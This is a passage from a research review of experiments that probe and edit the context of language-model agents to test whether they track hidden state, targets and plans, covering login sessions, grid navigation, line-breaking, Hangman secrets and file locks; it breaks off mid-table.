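Another experiment tested whether Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, tracks a state that is never written down. It used about 4,000 fake agent sessions containing tool calls, results and irrelevant material. Each session was subject to the rules of a login page: reading is always allowed, writing requires a login, a third failed login locks the account permanently, and logging out resets the failure count. A session can be logged in, locked, logged out with zero, one or two failures, or permanently in a "rule broken" state. The third failure prints the same error message as the first two, so a reader has to count the failures to know that the account is locked.

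The model read the sessions, and the experimenters trained a probe to identify the current state from the model's activations after each event. No session appeared in both the training and the test data.

| Method | All cases | Cases where order decides |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common state | 20% | – |
| Text baseline, using words and their counts | 76.9% | 53% |
| Best possible method that ignores order | – | 60.4% |
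| Probe | 88.6% | 80.8% |

The right-hand column covers cases in which the order of events affects the resulting state. For example, a login followed by a logout leaves the user logged out, while the reverse order leaves the user logged in. The probe beats any order-blind method by 20 points on these cases, which is good evidence that the activations reflect the order of events and not only which events occurred.

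Two controls support this. Probes scored much lower on a copy of the model with random weights. The experimenters also trained probes on arbitrary labels that depended only on the wording of the transcript, and found that the high scores in early layers came partly from memorised templates. They therefore reported results from layer 18, although probes on layer 4 were more accurate.

The text baseline is weak, though. The state follows from the events by fixed rules, so a short program could determine it from the transcript without error. The experiment shows that the model computes something about the state, but someone monitoring the login page would not need a probe to track it.

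The model failed at counting. When event counts alone could not distinguish two failures from a lockout, the probe was right in 50.8 per cent of cases, which is about chance. No layer gave meaningfully better results. Stating the rules at the start of the session raised accuracy only to 56 per cent.

### Confident errors and the split-half check

The probe made these mistakes with a confidence of 79 to 93 per cent. A probe's confidence depends on how far the activations lie from the probe's own decision boundary, and they can lie far from it even if the model does not represent whether the account is locked. The high confidence therefore does not establish that the model represented the account as locked.

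The experimenters used a split-half check to test whether the activations encoded a wrong state or no state at all. They trained two new probes on separate halves of the training sessions and compared them on the cases that the original probe had got wrong. If the activations encoded a definite but incorrect state, both new probes should detect it. The probes agreed in only 34 per cent of the cases, and in only 62 per cent for the pair of states with the highest agreement. The experimenters concluded that the model had not kept a count and that the probes' outputs were guesses.

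The errors were partly systematic, however. Right after a second failed login, the probe identified the state correctly 82 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 34 per cent after two to four uneventful turns and to 10 per cent after five to eight, mostly because it misclassified the state as locked. The experimenters describe this as the model growing more certain of a lockout. The probe may instead have learned a shortcut, for instance if long quiet stretches followed lockouts more often in the training sessions. But two probes that detected the same drift, or learned the same shortcut, should have agreed more often than these did, so neither explanation fits the results very well.

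The check is easy to run, and disagreement between the probes is a good reason not to treat a probe's error as the model's belief, though agreement is weaker evidence because both probes can learn the same shortcut. It is also unknown whether the state affected the model's behavior, because the model only read these transcripts and the experimenters dropped a planned test that would have given it a reason to write to a locked account.

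### Distance to a goal in a grid world

Most probes on language-model agents predict success or mistakes. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) uses them to predict, at each step, whether an agent in a simulated household or science laboratory is on course to succeed. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) probes the last token of a web agent's prompt to predict whether the agent is about to choose a page element that doesn't exist. Given one such mistake and one valid action picked at random, the probe gives the mistake a higher risk score 80 per cent of the time. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction fixed 85 per cent of the mistakes and spoiled 7 per cent of the valid actions. These probes give useful warnings, but they don't recover the value of a variable that the agent is trying to control.

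In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move towards a goal through grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. Before each move, the prompt showed the entire grid as text, with the agent, the goal and the walls marked. The researchers recorded activations at three tokens at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, and at three tokens at the end of its reasoning. From these activations they tried to decode a map of the grid, the next ten moves and the length of the shortest path to the goal.

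The remaining path length to the target is the closest thing to an error signal that anyone seems to have probed in a language-model agent. It falls to zero when the agent arrives, but nothing then pushes the agent away, so there is no disturbance to resist.

The table gives the results. R² is the share of the variation in path length that the probe accounts for. It is 1 if the probe's predictions are perfect and 0 if the probe always guesses the average.

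| Decoded quantity | Probe | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of each cell | Small neural network | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Next move | Two-layer decoder | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| Path length, average error | Small neural network | 3.16 steps | 2.67 steps |
| Path length, average error | Linear | 3.40 steps | 3.13 steps |
| Path length, R² | Small neural network | 0.40 | 0.36 |
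| Path length, R² | Linear | 0.42 | 0.47 |

Reasoning made the map harder to decode but the next move easier to decode. Plans of five or more moves were easier to decode before reasoning, but the decoder still got the first five moves right in only 7.3 per cent of cases, against 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the model's activations encode from the surroundings towards the choice of the next action. They also conclude that reasoning makes the model's representation of the distance more accurate. The average errors support that conclusion, but R² fell for the neural-network probe, so the improvement is less clear than they suggest.

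A powerful probe could solve the navigation problem itself instead of reading the model's solution. To guard against this, the researchers made the decoder predict all ten moves at once, so that it couldn't base later moves on earlier ones, and they compared decoders with one, two and four layers. The four-layer decoder was not consistently the best, which they take as evidence that the decoders weren't solving the problem themselves. The result gives some support to that conclusion, but a four-layer decoder trained on 3,000 trajectories could also do worse because it overfits.

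They also report that a linear probe identified only 39.1 per cent of cells on 11 by 11 grids, against 75.7 per cent for the neural-network probe. This comparison doesn't show that the model encodes the map non-linearly, as they infer. Both probes received the activations together with the coordinates of the cell in question. For any given grid, a linear probe of this kind can only divide the plane into convex regions, at most one for each type of cell, so it could not reproduce scattered walls even if the activations encoded every wall perfectly.

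Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the agent acted on the decoded map. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid, 58 per cent were optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that some mistakes came from an imprecise internal map. Across all moves, though, the real grid matched the agent's behaviour better, with about 87 per cent of moves optimal on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the decoded map.

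Copying in one layer's activations from a run where the agent or the goal stood elsewhere did not change the action in any of 456 attempts. Copying in all layers together did change it, but only at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the action. Changing the activations at the end of the prompt therefore had no effect on the agent's action, even though probes could read the map there.

Arghal and colleagues also designed the task to require no memory. When they hid cells until the agent came near them, GPT-OSS-20B and a stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, both retraced their steps, walked towards known dead ends, and rarely reasoned about their past moves. The researchers left that version for later work, so they didn't test with probes whether an agent keeps track of what it can no longer see.

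### A target, a current value and the difference between them

The clearest decoding of a regulator's set point, current value and error comes from a model that was predicting text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and check whether the next word fits. The researchers found representations of the width, the count and the number of characters remaining, which correspond to the set point, the current value and the error with its sign reversed.

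A linear probe for the character count reached an R² of 0.985. Probes that chose among 150 possible counts were typically off by about five characters. Subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, so the model uses the count. Removing the count from the activations worsened predictions mainly where the next token was a line break.

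Claude 3.5 Haiku can evidently keep a rough count of the characters in a line, up to 150, while Qwen2.5-1.5B could not keep count of three failed logins. Model size and practice may both contribute to the difference. Fixed-width text is common in training data, and Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny models learn to break lines. Models probably get less practice at keeping a running total of temperature errors, as with failed logins.

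Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with probes and interventions alone and made little progress. They later realised that they had been training probes for quantities the model did not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. A probe for the temperature error in a heated box could fail for the same reason, because the model might compare the reading with the target without cleanly representing the difference in degrees.

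A representation also takes time to become useful. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small model trained on the same task with a single line width. Removing the part of the activations associated with the character count had no effect on the model's predictions early in training, but the effect grew as the representation formed.

### Three obstacles

Several difficulties stand between these results and a probe for a variable under regulation.

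**A probe may recover only what the prompt has just stated.** In the grid world, every prompt contained the full grid, and Arghal and colleagues report no text baseline. One such baseline would count the rows and columns between the agent and the goal. This count gives the exact path length in a grid without obstacles, and the probe might not beat it in a maze. The language-model controllers of the heated box and the greenhouse also received the temperature and the target at every decision.

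When the variable is left out of the text, as in the login sessions, it can't simply be copied from there. But if it follows from the text, a monitor can still calculate it without a probe. A probe is most useful when the model gets the calculation wrong or misreads a number. For example, Qwen-3's explanations in the heated-box study contained incorrect temperatures, and a probe might show which number the model used.

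**A probe at the last token may miss information held at earlier positions.** A language model's attention heads can fetch information from earlier tokens when it is needed. Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the line width at the line-break tokens. Partway through a line, certain attention heads compare the current count with this width, and they respond most strongly when the count is slightly below it. A probe on the current token may therefore detect the result of the comparison more easily than the width itself.

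The instruction to hold the box at 26 °C may appear thousands of tokens before the latest reading. The activations at the final token must encode the next heater command, but not necessarily the target, so experimenters can train probes at several positions, including the tokens of the instruction. But a probe that finds 26 at the words "Hold 26 °C" has only recovered the prompt, so they would also have to show that the heater command depends on the value encoded there. Tools that translate activations into words can't find a target that is in a notes file and has not yet entered the context, because they also read only activations.

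**Good regulation removes the variation that a probe learns from.** The usual measure of a probe for a number is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the probe) / (variance of the quantity)

Suppose that a temperature probe has a mean squared error of 0.09, which means that it is typically off by 0.3 °C. If the temperature varies with a standard deviation of 3 °C, its variance is 9 and R² is 0.99. If a good controller reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 °C, the variance is 0.01 and R² is −8. The probe is no less accurate in degrees, but always guessing the average would now be much better. A probe for Qwen-3's error in the heated box, which averaged 0.086 °C, would have faced roughly this situation. (A probe for the temperature would have had an easier task, because the set point moved during the run.)

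Tight regulation can also weaken the probe itself. A probe trained on data from a box that is always close to 26 °C can score well by answering 26 whatever the activations contain, and it would have had little chance to learn what they look like at 20 °C. It would then give wrong readings when the regulation fails, which is when a monitor needs it.

### Training on disturbed runs

Disturbing the loop during both training and testing of the probe fixes this. The test for the controlled variable already requires disturbances, so its runs can also be used to train and test the probe. Under the proportional controller, the temperature has a standard deviation of about 1.7 °C during that test's cycle of open lid and lamp, so the same probe, still off by 0.3 °C, would score 0.97.

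Allchin used a related method. The results of probing an agent on its own play depend both on how well the network tracks the automaton's state and on how much the agent keeps the automaton in a few states. Allchin therefore also ran the trained networks on entirely random symbols and trained new probes on those runs. The overall results hardly changed, but the new probes could not recover the state for 10 of the 47 automata on which the original probe had succeeded.

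Fully random heater settings would give a language model a rather unnatural history, and its activations might differ from those in normal use. It seems safer to combine ordinary operation with physical disturbances and an occasional random setting. The test runs should include kinds of disturbance that were absent from training. The data should be split into training and test sets by run rather than by minute, because neighbouring minutes are nearly identical. The experimenter should report the probe's error in degrees alongside R², and compare the probe with a text baseline on the same runs.

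### A regulated quantity inside the network

The obstacles are smaller if the regulated quantity is itself an activation. Ruffenach (2026), in *Agentic Control in Variational Language Models*, describes a small language model in which some hidden units draw their values at random from a distribution that the network computes. If the means of these distributions shrink towards zero, the units may stop carrying information. If the means grow too large, the units become unreliable. A regulator therefore tries to keep their activity within a band during training. One of the quantities it tracks is the latent energy,

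μ² = (1/U)·Σ μ(u)²

where μ(u) is the mean for unit u and U is the number of units.

Anyone with access to the network can calculate this variable exactly, so there is no need to train a probe for it. It does not depend on a thermometer reading in the prompt, and no part of it is in a notes file. But even here, the target and the rule that penalises deviations are in the training program rather than the network.

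The evidence that the regulator works is modest. The target for the latent energy was 0.10, but its value in the final model was 0.049, with 8 per cent of units above the upper limit of the band. Ruffenach compared the model with one that had no random units, but not with the same model trained without the regulator, so the experiments don't show how much the regulator contributed to stability.

After training, the regulator stops and a separate controller takes over. It runs the model several times on the same text, calculates how uncertain the predictions are, and uses fixed thresholds to decide whether to answer, compute further, retrieve more context or abstain. In a test of 200 next-word predictions, it answered 180 and got 17.8 per cent of those right. The controller responds to uncertainty but has no target value for it, so by the definition used for the heated box, only the training-time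 loop is an attempt at regulation.

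## Experiments that remove or replace what the context holds

Probes could decode a map of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activations at the end of its prompt, but changing those activations did not change the model's next move. To show that an action depends on something, an experimenter has to intervene on it, and the context is the easiest thing to change because editing it doesn't require access to the model's weights.

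In the heated box, an experiment could change "Hold 26 °C" to "Hold 24 °C" in the prompt. If the heater command then changes by more than the model's random variation, the command depends on that line. Decoding and the split-half check can't establish this because they only read activations.

Deleting the line is a cruder test than replacing the number. Deletion also shortens the context, shifts everything after it, and may alert the model that something is missing. A new number leaves the rest alone and predicts which way the command should move. Either test can miss a real dependence if a copy of the target survives elsewhere, for example in the agent's own earlier remarks. (An experimenter can also swap the agent's written reasoning or leave it with outdated notes.)

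Three studies from 2026 varied what an agent's context contained. None of their tasks required the agent to hold a quantity steady against disturbances, but their designs could be adapted to a task that does.

### Replay pairing

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Don't Persist*, compared an agent's activations with and without a plan in its context. The agent was Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. It played ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating an object and putting it in the right place. Their method, replay pairing, works as follows:

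1. At the agent's second step, the software inserts a request for a complete plan. The agent replies, and both the request and the plan stay in its history.
2. The agent plays on. Before each response, the software records the activations at the last token of the prompt.
3. The experimenters replay the game with a history that lacks the request and the plan. They feed in the actions and observations of the original run, record activations at the same points, and discard whatever the model outputs.
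4. For each action and each layer, they calculate the cosine distance between the two recordings.

If h_A is the activation vector with the plan in the history and h_B the vector without it, the distance is

D = 1 − (h_A·h_B) / (|h_A|·|h_B|)

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. Before the plan, the two histories are identical, so the distance is zero apart from rounding.

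Across 80 tasks and 15 layers, the average distance was 0.453 at the first action after the plan, 0.110 at the second and about 0.027 by the fifth. These distances correspond to angles of roughly 57, 27 and 13 degrees, so the plan still had a measurable effect at the second action. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar drop, from 0.382 to 0.068. But in an exploratory analysis of Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it acts, the distance grew to about 0.13 as the game went on, so not all language-model agents show a rapid decline.

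### Why the authors withdrew their conclusion

The abstract of *Plans Don't Persist*, published in June 2026, took the drop as evidence that standard agents keep no lasting internal copy of a plan and have to reread its text. The current version, retitled *Plans Fade Fast*, no longer draws this inference. It presents replay pairing as a way to test whether keeping an exchange in the history still changes the model's current computation.

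The original inference fails because the plan stayed in the history, where the agent could still read it while the distance fell. The distance might well stay high for an agent that consulted its plan before every action, so a falling distance is poor evidence that an agent depends on the plan's text.

The other history never contained the plan, so the comparison couldn't test whether anything survives its removal. To test that, the experimenter would have to include the plan in both histories and then delete it from one. The revised paper lists this among the controls a study needs before using replay pairing to decide which text to remove.

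The replayed actions appear in both histories, and they also reveal the plan because an agent that had the plan chose them. Suppose we delete "Hold 26 °C" from the heated-box history but replay the original heater settings. The agent asked for 6 units at 20 °C and 3 units at 23 °C. A straight line through these two points reaches zero at 26 °C, so after two steps the shortened history contains enough information to work out the target. The distance between the two histories' activations could then shrink even if every command depended on the target.

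The length and position of the plan exchange may also affect the distance. The exchange makes one history longer and is probably the most recent item in that history at the first action. By the second action, both histories end with the same action and observation. Mehta and Datta did not compare the plan with filler text of equal length or with a shuffled plan, so we can't tell how much of the distance comes from the plan's content.

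For HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages, the June version reported that the distance fell even faster, from 0.445 to 0.036, but these data had a more basic fault. The agent gave its plan and its next action in a single reply, and after the first measurement the software added that whole reply to the history that was supposed to lack the plan. Both histories therefore contained the plan by the second measurement. The archive also has 49 runs at the first action but only 25 at the second, and its averages cover all 81 layers instead of 15. The current version excludes these data.

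Models that write out their reasoning create more copies of the plan. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B often restates parts of the plan in its reasoning before an action, so much of the plan remains after the original exchange is removed. In the June version, Mehta and Datta removed past reasoning from the plan-free history only, and reported that this more than doubled the distance. They have since dropped that figure because the two measurements came from separate, partly random games. They now report five pairs with the reasoning removed from both histories, and the distance at the second action averages 0.031. In the heated box, an earlier remark such as "still two degrees below 26" would have the same effect as a restated plan.

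The paper also reports a probe trained to predict the distance using the activations of the agent that had the plan. On new tasks the probe reached an R² of 0.847, but a predictor given only the step number reached 0.575. The activations encode the step number almost perfectly, and the distance falls with each step, so much of the probe's success could come from the step number.

The June version's claim of early warning is unconvincing for the same reason. That version reported that the probe raised an alarm on average 4.45 steps before the agent's actions departed from its plan. But the distance fell early in all six types of task, so an alarm tied to it would probably also go off in many of the 49 games, out of 80, in which the agent never departed from the plan. The current version's analysis of this delay doesn't use a trained probe.

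### Cutting the history short

Mehta and Datta separately tested whether the agent still succeeded after losing part of its history. Llama-3.1-70B attempted 30 ALFWorld tasks five times under each of four policies. Three kept only the standing instructions and the four most recent messages, and two of these also restored the plan in some form.

| Policy | What the agent could see | Successful runs |
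|---|---|---|
| Full history | Everything | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Naive eviction | Instructions and the last four messages | 33 of 150 (22.0%) |
| Plan protected | The same, plus the plan | 31 of 150 (20.7%) |
| Probe-triggered reminders | The same, plus the plan when a probe signalled that it had faded | 37 of 150 (24.7%) |

Removing the older history lowered the success rate by 34.7 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the agent depended on something in it. The June abstract attributed this drop to "naive plan eviction", which is misleading because the policy also removed old observations, actions and results. When the experimenters protected the plan, success did not recover at all, so the plan was probably not what mattered, or at least was not sufficient without the rest. The differences among the three shortened versions are well within what chance would produce.

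It is unknown what information the agent was missing. For example, it may have forgotten which cupboards it had already searched. The revised paper recommends preserving the goal, constraints, recent observations, important tool results and unfinished subgoals, but the test did not restore these one at a time. The policies also left different amounts of text in the context, and the surviving records lack results for individual tasks.

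In other experiments, Mehta and Datta repeatedly reinserted the plan into the context of an agent that could take up to 200 steps. The number of tasks it solved differed by at most one from the number solved by agents without reminders. They also added the activation direction associated with the plan to layer 32. After three sets of runs, this seemed to raise success by 8.9 points, but two further sets showed a fall of 10 points, and the overall effect was close to zero. Reversals like this are a reason to repeat interventions on agents whose outputs are randomly sampled.

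### A decisive field

Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, replaced specific pieces of information instead of cutting whole stretches of history. Jia uses "causal state binding" to mean an agent's tendency to act on the information that should decide a case and to ignore irrelevant changes. "Causal" refers to the experimenter's edits to the prompt, and Jia makes no claim about mechanisms inside the model.

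In the main benchmark, the model answers with one of six action codes: choose A, choose B, veto, defer, recall an earlier commitment, or mark the case as invalid. Option A is the starting choice. The experimenter then makes one change and sets the correct answer before the model responds.

| Change to the case | Correct action |
|---|---|
| None | Choose A |
| The decisive reason now favours B | Choose B |
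| An earlier commitment conflicts with the immediate choice | Recall the commitment |
| A hard constraint rules out the choice | Veto |
| A long-term commitment supports the choice | Choose A |
| An irrelevant cue appears | Choose A |

For each kind of information, the score is

B = P(correct action after a relevant change) − P(changed action after an irrelevant one)

The subtraction penalises an agent that changes its decision whenever anything in the prompt changes. An agent with all its components scored 0.973 for reasons and 0.989 for vetoes. Without its reasoning component, it scored −0.044 for reasons but still 0.954 for vetoes. Without its veto component, the pattern reversed. The prompt also included a rule about the disabled component, so the apparent separation may reflect the model following that rule.

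Jia then ran removal tests on open-weight models, with three kinds of scaffold and 20 families of tasks. In the strictest test, on Qwen2.5-32B, Jia deleted the field that should decide the case and kept the other information and the list of actions. Accuracy was 0.998 with the field and 0.037 without it. In another test, on four models, Jia replaced the field with one from a different case, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.895.

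An accuracy of 0.037 is much worse than the roughly 0.17 expected from choosing randomly among six actions. Without the field, the model apparently kept choosing another action that was rarely correct. Removing all the structured fields reduced accuracy by less, 0.550 on average across the four models, perhaps because the fields that remained in the strict test steered the model towards a wrong answer. The drop to 0.037 therefore shows that the field changed what the model did, but the model may still have had some basis for a choice without it.

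A less thorough deletion lowered accuracy by only 0.041 on average across the four models. Jia attributes this small drop to how the deletion worked. The prompt presumably still contained the decisive information elsewhere. An experimenter who ran only this version might have concluded that the models hardly used the field.

Jia also controlled for prompt length, which Mehta and Datta had not done. In a small test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the prompts with and without the decisive field had the same number of tokens. Accuracy was 0.900 with the field and 0.325 with only a statement of which actions were common, so the difference did not come from length.

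### When the field contains the answer

The near-perfect accuracy is less impressive given the wording of the fields. Jia gives examples from a companion test with the same 20 task families and four possible actions. One field states that the evidence "selects ACT_B", and another that a hard constraint "requires ACT_VETO". In all 240 trials in which the model saw only the decisive field, that field named the correct action. Jia acknowledges this in an audit and describes the test as one of following the field, not of hidden reasoning.

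GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-Max both scored 100 per cent when given only this field and 3.3 per cent when given only the surrounding description. A program that searched the prompt for an action code would also have scored 100 per cent in the first condition. If the fields in the Qwen2.5-32B test had similar wording, its accuracy of 0.998 mainly shows that the model copies an instruction when given one.

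In the heated box, the equivalent would be the note "Set the heater to 6". An agent that obeys it depends on the note, but the comparison between the temperature and the target happened before the note was written. A more informative note would give the target and leave the agent to work out the setting. The experimenter could then check whether the command changes in the right direction and by the right amount.

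The scrambled fields are more revealing because they make the instruction conflict with the case. GPT-5.4-mini followed a field from another case 95.8 per cent of the time, and Qwen3-Max did so 53.3 per cent of the time. Both models had used correct fields perfectly, so that test did not show this difference. Jia also wrote a short program that checked whether a field belonged to the current case and deferred the decision if it didn't. With this check in the scaffold, both models acted on a wrong field only 3.3 per cent of the time.

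### Finding the file to change

Jia's other main test used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software bug reports with known fixes. Six models had to name the files that needed changing. A prediction counted as a success if the known fix changed at least one of the model's top three files and the answer broke no hard rule, such as the rule against naming a file that doesn't exist.

Jia tested whether causal state binding could predict these successes. For each model and fault report, Jia compared the answers the model gave when the relevant information was present, removed or scrambled, and combined the results into a binding score. This information came from the report and the project's files, not from the known fix. Without the binding score, a statistical model predicted success from the language model's identity, the project, the length of the report, the consistency of the answers and several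 other features. Its AUC was 0.873, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 87.3 per cent of the time. Adding the binding score raised this to 93.5 per cent.

This test goes beyond the action codes by linking the measure to a realistic task whose answer is not simply given in the prompt. The improvement appeared for all six models and regardless of which project Jia left out. However, following scrambled information also counted as a hard violation, so the outcome may partly measure the same behaviour as the binding score. The score also uses extra runs of the model on the same fault, which could indicate how hard that fault is.

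The SWE-bench result supports binding as a predictor of whether a model finds the right file, but not of whether it can complete the repair. In an exploratory test of two models on 50 faults each, only one of the 100 attempts fixed the fault. A later test with stricter checks produced eight usable patches, none of which worked.

### A secret that nobody wrote down

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the context never contained the information. Language models hosted the word-guessing game, in which the host thinks of a word, the player guesses letters, and the host shows where each correct letter belongs. A model may choose a word in its private reasoning, but many chat interfaces discard that reasoning after each turn, so at the next guess the model has only the public conversation. Codex instead sends the reasoning back in encrypted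 form.

Baldelli and colleagues argue that no such agent can guarantee both secrecy and consistency. Let H be the public conversation so far and x the player's latest guess. The agent draws its reply y from a probability distribution that depends on nothing else:

y ~ π(· | H, x)

Suppose the visible pattern is "_ a _ e _", both "water" and "paper" are still possible, and the player guesses W. If the secret word is "water", the host must fill in the first letter. If it is "paper", the host must say there is no W. But H and x are the same in both cases, so the distribution of replies is the same too, and the host can't always give the right reply for both words. The host could avoid the problem by revealing the word in the conversation, but then the word would no longer be secret.

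The proof assumes that the same agent could have chosen either word. An agent whose weights made it choose "water" in every game would satisfy the paper's definitions of secrecy and consistency without any memory, since it could recover the word each time, although a player could guess the word after playing once. Similarly, a box agent trained to keep rooms at 21 °C could recover that temperature without memory.

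A host that hasn't chosen a word can also seem faultless in a single game, as long as some word fits all its answers. Baldelli and colleagues made several copies of the conversation after four turns. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate word. The five candidates all fitted the clues and included the revealed word. The model passed if it said yes to the revealed word, said no to the other four, and had not already disclosed it. They ran 50 games for each combination of model and memory system.

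The same method was used for a medical exercise in which the model plays a patient whose illness it chooses and keeps secret. The table gives the percentage of games that passed.

| What the agent kept between turns | Hangman: GPT-OSS 20B / 120B | Hangman: Qwen3 32B / 235B | Illness: GPT-OSS 20B / 120B | Illness: Qwen3 32B / 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2 / 12 | 4 / 12 | 2 / 26 | 12 / 14 |
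| All private reasoning | 94 / 82 | 94 / 98 | 66 / 54 | 16 / 82 |
| Private notes, updated when the model chose | 50 / 72 | 12 / 78 | 46 / 50 | 14 / 26 |
| Private notes, updated every turn | 76 / 98 | 92 / 100 | 70 / 96 | 18 / 56 |

Both rows for private notes refer to the version in which the model rewrote the whole note at each update. The notes were a short block of text that the scaffold stored and placed in the model's instructions at every turn. They usually contained fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the full private reasoning. They were still enough for Qwen3-235B to pass all 50 Hangman games when the scaffold forced it to update them every turn.

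None of the four existing memory systems tested, which retrieve useful facts from past conversation, passed more than 14 per cent of the Hangman games, because they record only what was said and neither side had said the secret word. The illness results are less uniform. GPT-OSS-120B passed 50 per cent of the games with one of these systems, Mem0, compared with 26 per cent without it. Only a limited number of illnesses fit a given list of symptoms, so the model may sometimes have reconstructed the same choice from the conversation.

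Even with private notes, Qwen3-32B passed only 18 per cent of the illness games. Its typical mistake in that task was to reveal the illness in the conversation. Models without the secret failed in other ways. GPT-OSS-20B tended to reject every candidate, including the one it had revealed, while GPT-OSS-120B often accepted several different words in Hangman.

The notes are hidden only from the user. The word appears in the full prompt, so a fair text baseline for a probe must include everything the scaffold sent to the model. Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that hidden notes make an agent harder to examine unless its operator monitors them. If an agent has no notes and its interface discards its reasoning, there is no stored choice for a probe to detect at turn three. The probe could predict the word the model later reveals only as far as the conversation and the model's habits make that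 word predictable.

### The three designs in the heated box

To adapt replay pairing to the box, we would run two copies of the agent with "Hold 26 °C" in their contexts until the temperature settles. We would then delete the target from one copy's context, open both lids and let each agent set its own heater. With the proportional rule from the first section (k = 1 and b = 0.5), the copy that still has the target settles at 24 °C. If the other copy falls back on a habit of keeping rooms at 21 °C, it settles at 19 °C. That difference would show that regulation around 26 °C depends on the deleted line. If both settle at 24 °C, the agent must be getting the target from another carrier, and we would first check its own earlier heater settings. We would use the temperatures to judge whether the line affects regulation, because the distance between the two copies' activations would indicate only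 whether it affects the computation.

Jia's design can measure how strongly the command depends on the target. If the reading is 25 °C and the stored target changes from 26 to 24, the proportional agent should change its command from +1 to −1. With a target of 22, the command should be −3. The experimenter would also change an irrelevant number, such as the box's serial number, and insert a target that belongs to another box. An agent that responds only to the right number, and by the right amount, is using the set point. This tests only single decisions, so a separate test with the lid open would be needed to show that the loop holds the temperature steady.

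Forking the conversation is also a way to look for a target that the agent chose but never stated. The experimenter would let the agent pick a temperature between 22 and 28 °C and keep the box there. Once the temperature had settled, the experimenter would copy the whole state, then briefly warm one copy with a lamp and cool the other by opening its lid. If both copies return to the same temperature, the agent has a stable target. The agent could infer that target from the past readings, so the experimenter should repeat the test with only the latest reading in the context. An agent that still returns both copies to their earlier temperature must be using private notes, another carrier or a fixed habit. Many runs would identify a habit, because the agent would choose the same temperature every time.

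## The file-lock experiment: written reasoning, stored notes and state readouts

Deleting a line from the context can show whether an agent uses it, but not what the agent does when the line stays and becomes wrong. In a control loop, a stored reading becomes wrong whenever a disturbance moves the variable. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied this problem in a small file system whose locks keep changing. They compared an agent's stored notes, current reasoning, answers about the locks, activations and commands within one task.

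### The file system

There are three log files, alpha.log, beta.log and gamma.log, and a fourth file called report.txt. Each file is in one of two folders, /logs or /archive, and is either locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to the archive, never touch a locked file, and leave report.txt locked at the end. It issues one command per turn for at most eight turns. Checking whether a file is locked uses one of these turns.

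The first message lists each file as locked or unlocked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job picks a file at random and flips its lock. The next message identifies the file, but not whether it is now locked or unlocked. The agent can work this out because the prompt always contains all earlier messages and commands. A short program that replays them recovers the state of every lock exactly.

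The two main models were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, open-weight models with about 8 and 9 billion parameters. Both can reason in a separate block before replying or skip this step, so the experimenters could turn reasoning off without changing the weights. With reasoning off, the model wrote only a command.

The experimenters also varied how much of the agent's earlier replies stayed in the prompt. They kept everything, removed only the reasoning blocks (the default for these models), or kept only the commands. Removing the reasoning blocks leaves the visible part of each reply, which often contains a remark such as "beta.log is unlocked". Mouseli and Moayedi call this visible text the agent's notes. These notes are in the conversation, not a separate file, but a scaffold that pastes a notes file into every prompt would give the model much the same information.

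### One episode by hand

In one episode, Qwen3-8B ran with reasoning off. At the start, beta.log and gamma.log were in /logs, both locked, and the other two files were already in the archive.

| Command | Reply | Lock of beta.log afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Go to /logs | Now in /logs | Locked |
| 2. List the files | beta.log and gamma.log; the job flipped gamma.log | Locked |
| 3. Check gamma.log | Unlocked | Locked |
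| 4. Move gamma.log | Moved; the job flipped beta.log | Unlocked |
| 5. Check beta.log | Unlocked | Unlocked |
| 6. Move beta.log | Moved; the job flipped beta.log | Locked |
| 7. Check beta.log | Locked | Locked |
| 8. Finish | – | Locked |

If we write 1 for locked and 0 for unlocked, the lock of a file that the agent has neither checked nor changed is

L(now) = (L(start) + number of flips) mod 2

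For beta.log, the sum is 1 at the start, 2 after one flip and 3 after two, so the lock value changes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. Flips form a permutation automaton, the type of automaton on which Allchin's probes failed most often.

The agent broke no rule here, but it relied on checks, so it did not need to count flips. An agent that could count would not have needed the check at command 5, and the check at command 7 was pointless because beta.log was already in the archive.

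Suppose the agent had noted "beta.log is unlocked" after command 5 and then used command 6 for something else. The job's second flip would have made the note wrong while the file was still in /logs, so moving the file at command 7 would have broken the rule.

### Generating reasoning and retaining it

The main measure, the violation rate V, is the number of attempts to move or delete a locked file divided by the number of attempts to move or delete any file that was in /logs at the time. An episode counts as a success if the agent finished the task without touching a locked file or deleting anything.

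| Reasoning before each command | Kept from earlier replies | Qwen3-8B: violations | Qwen3-8B: success | Qwen3.5-9B: violations | Qwen3.5-9B: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands | 22.8% | 44% | 15.2% | 35% |
| Yes | Commands | 1.9% | 76% | 4.8% | 53% |
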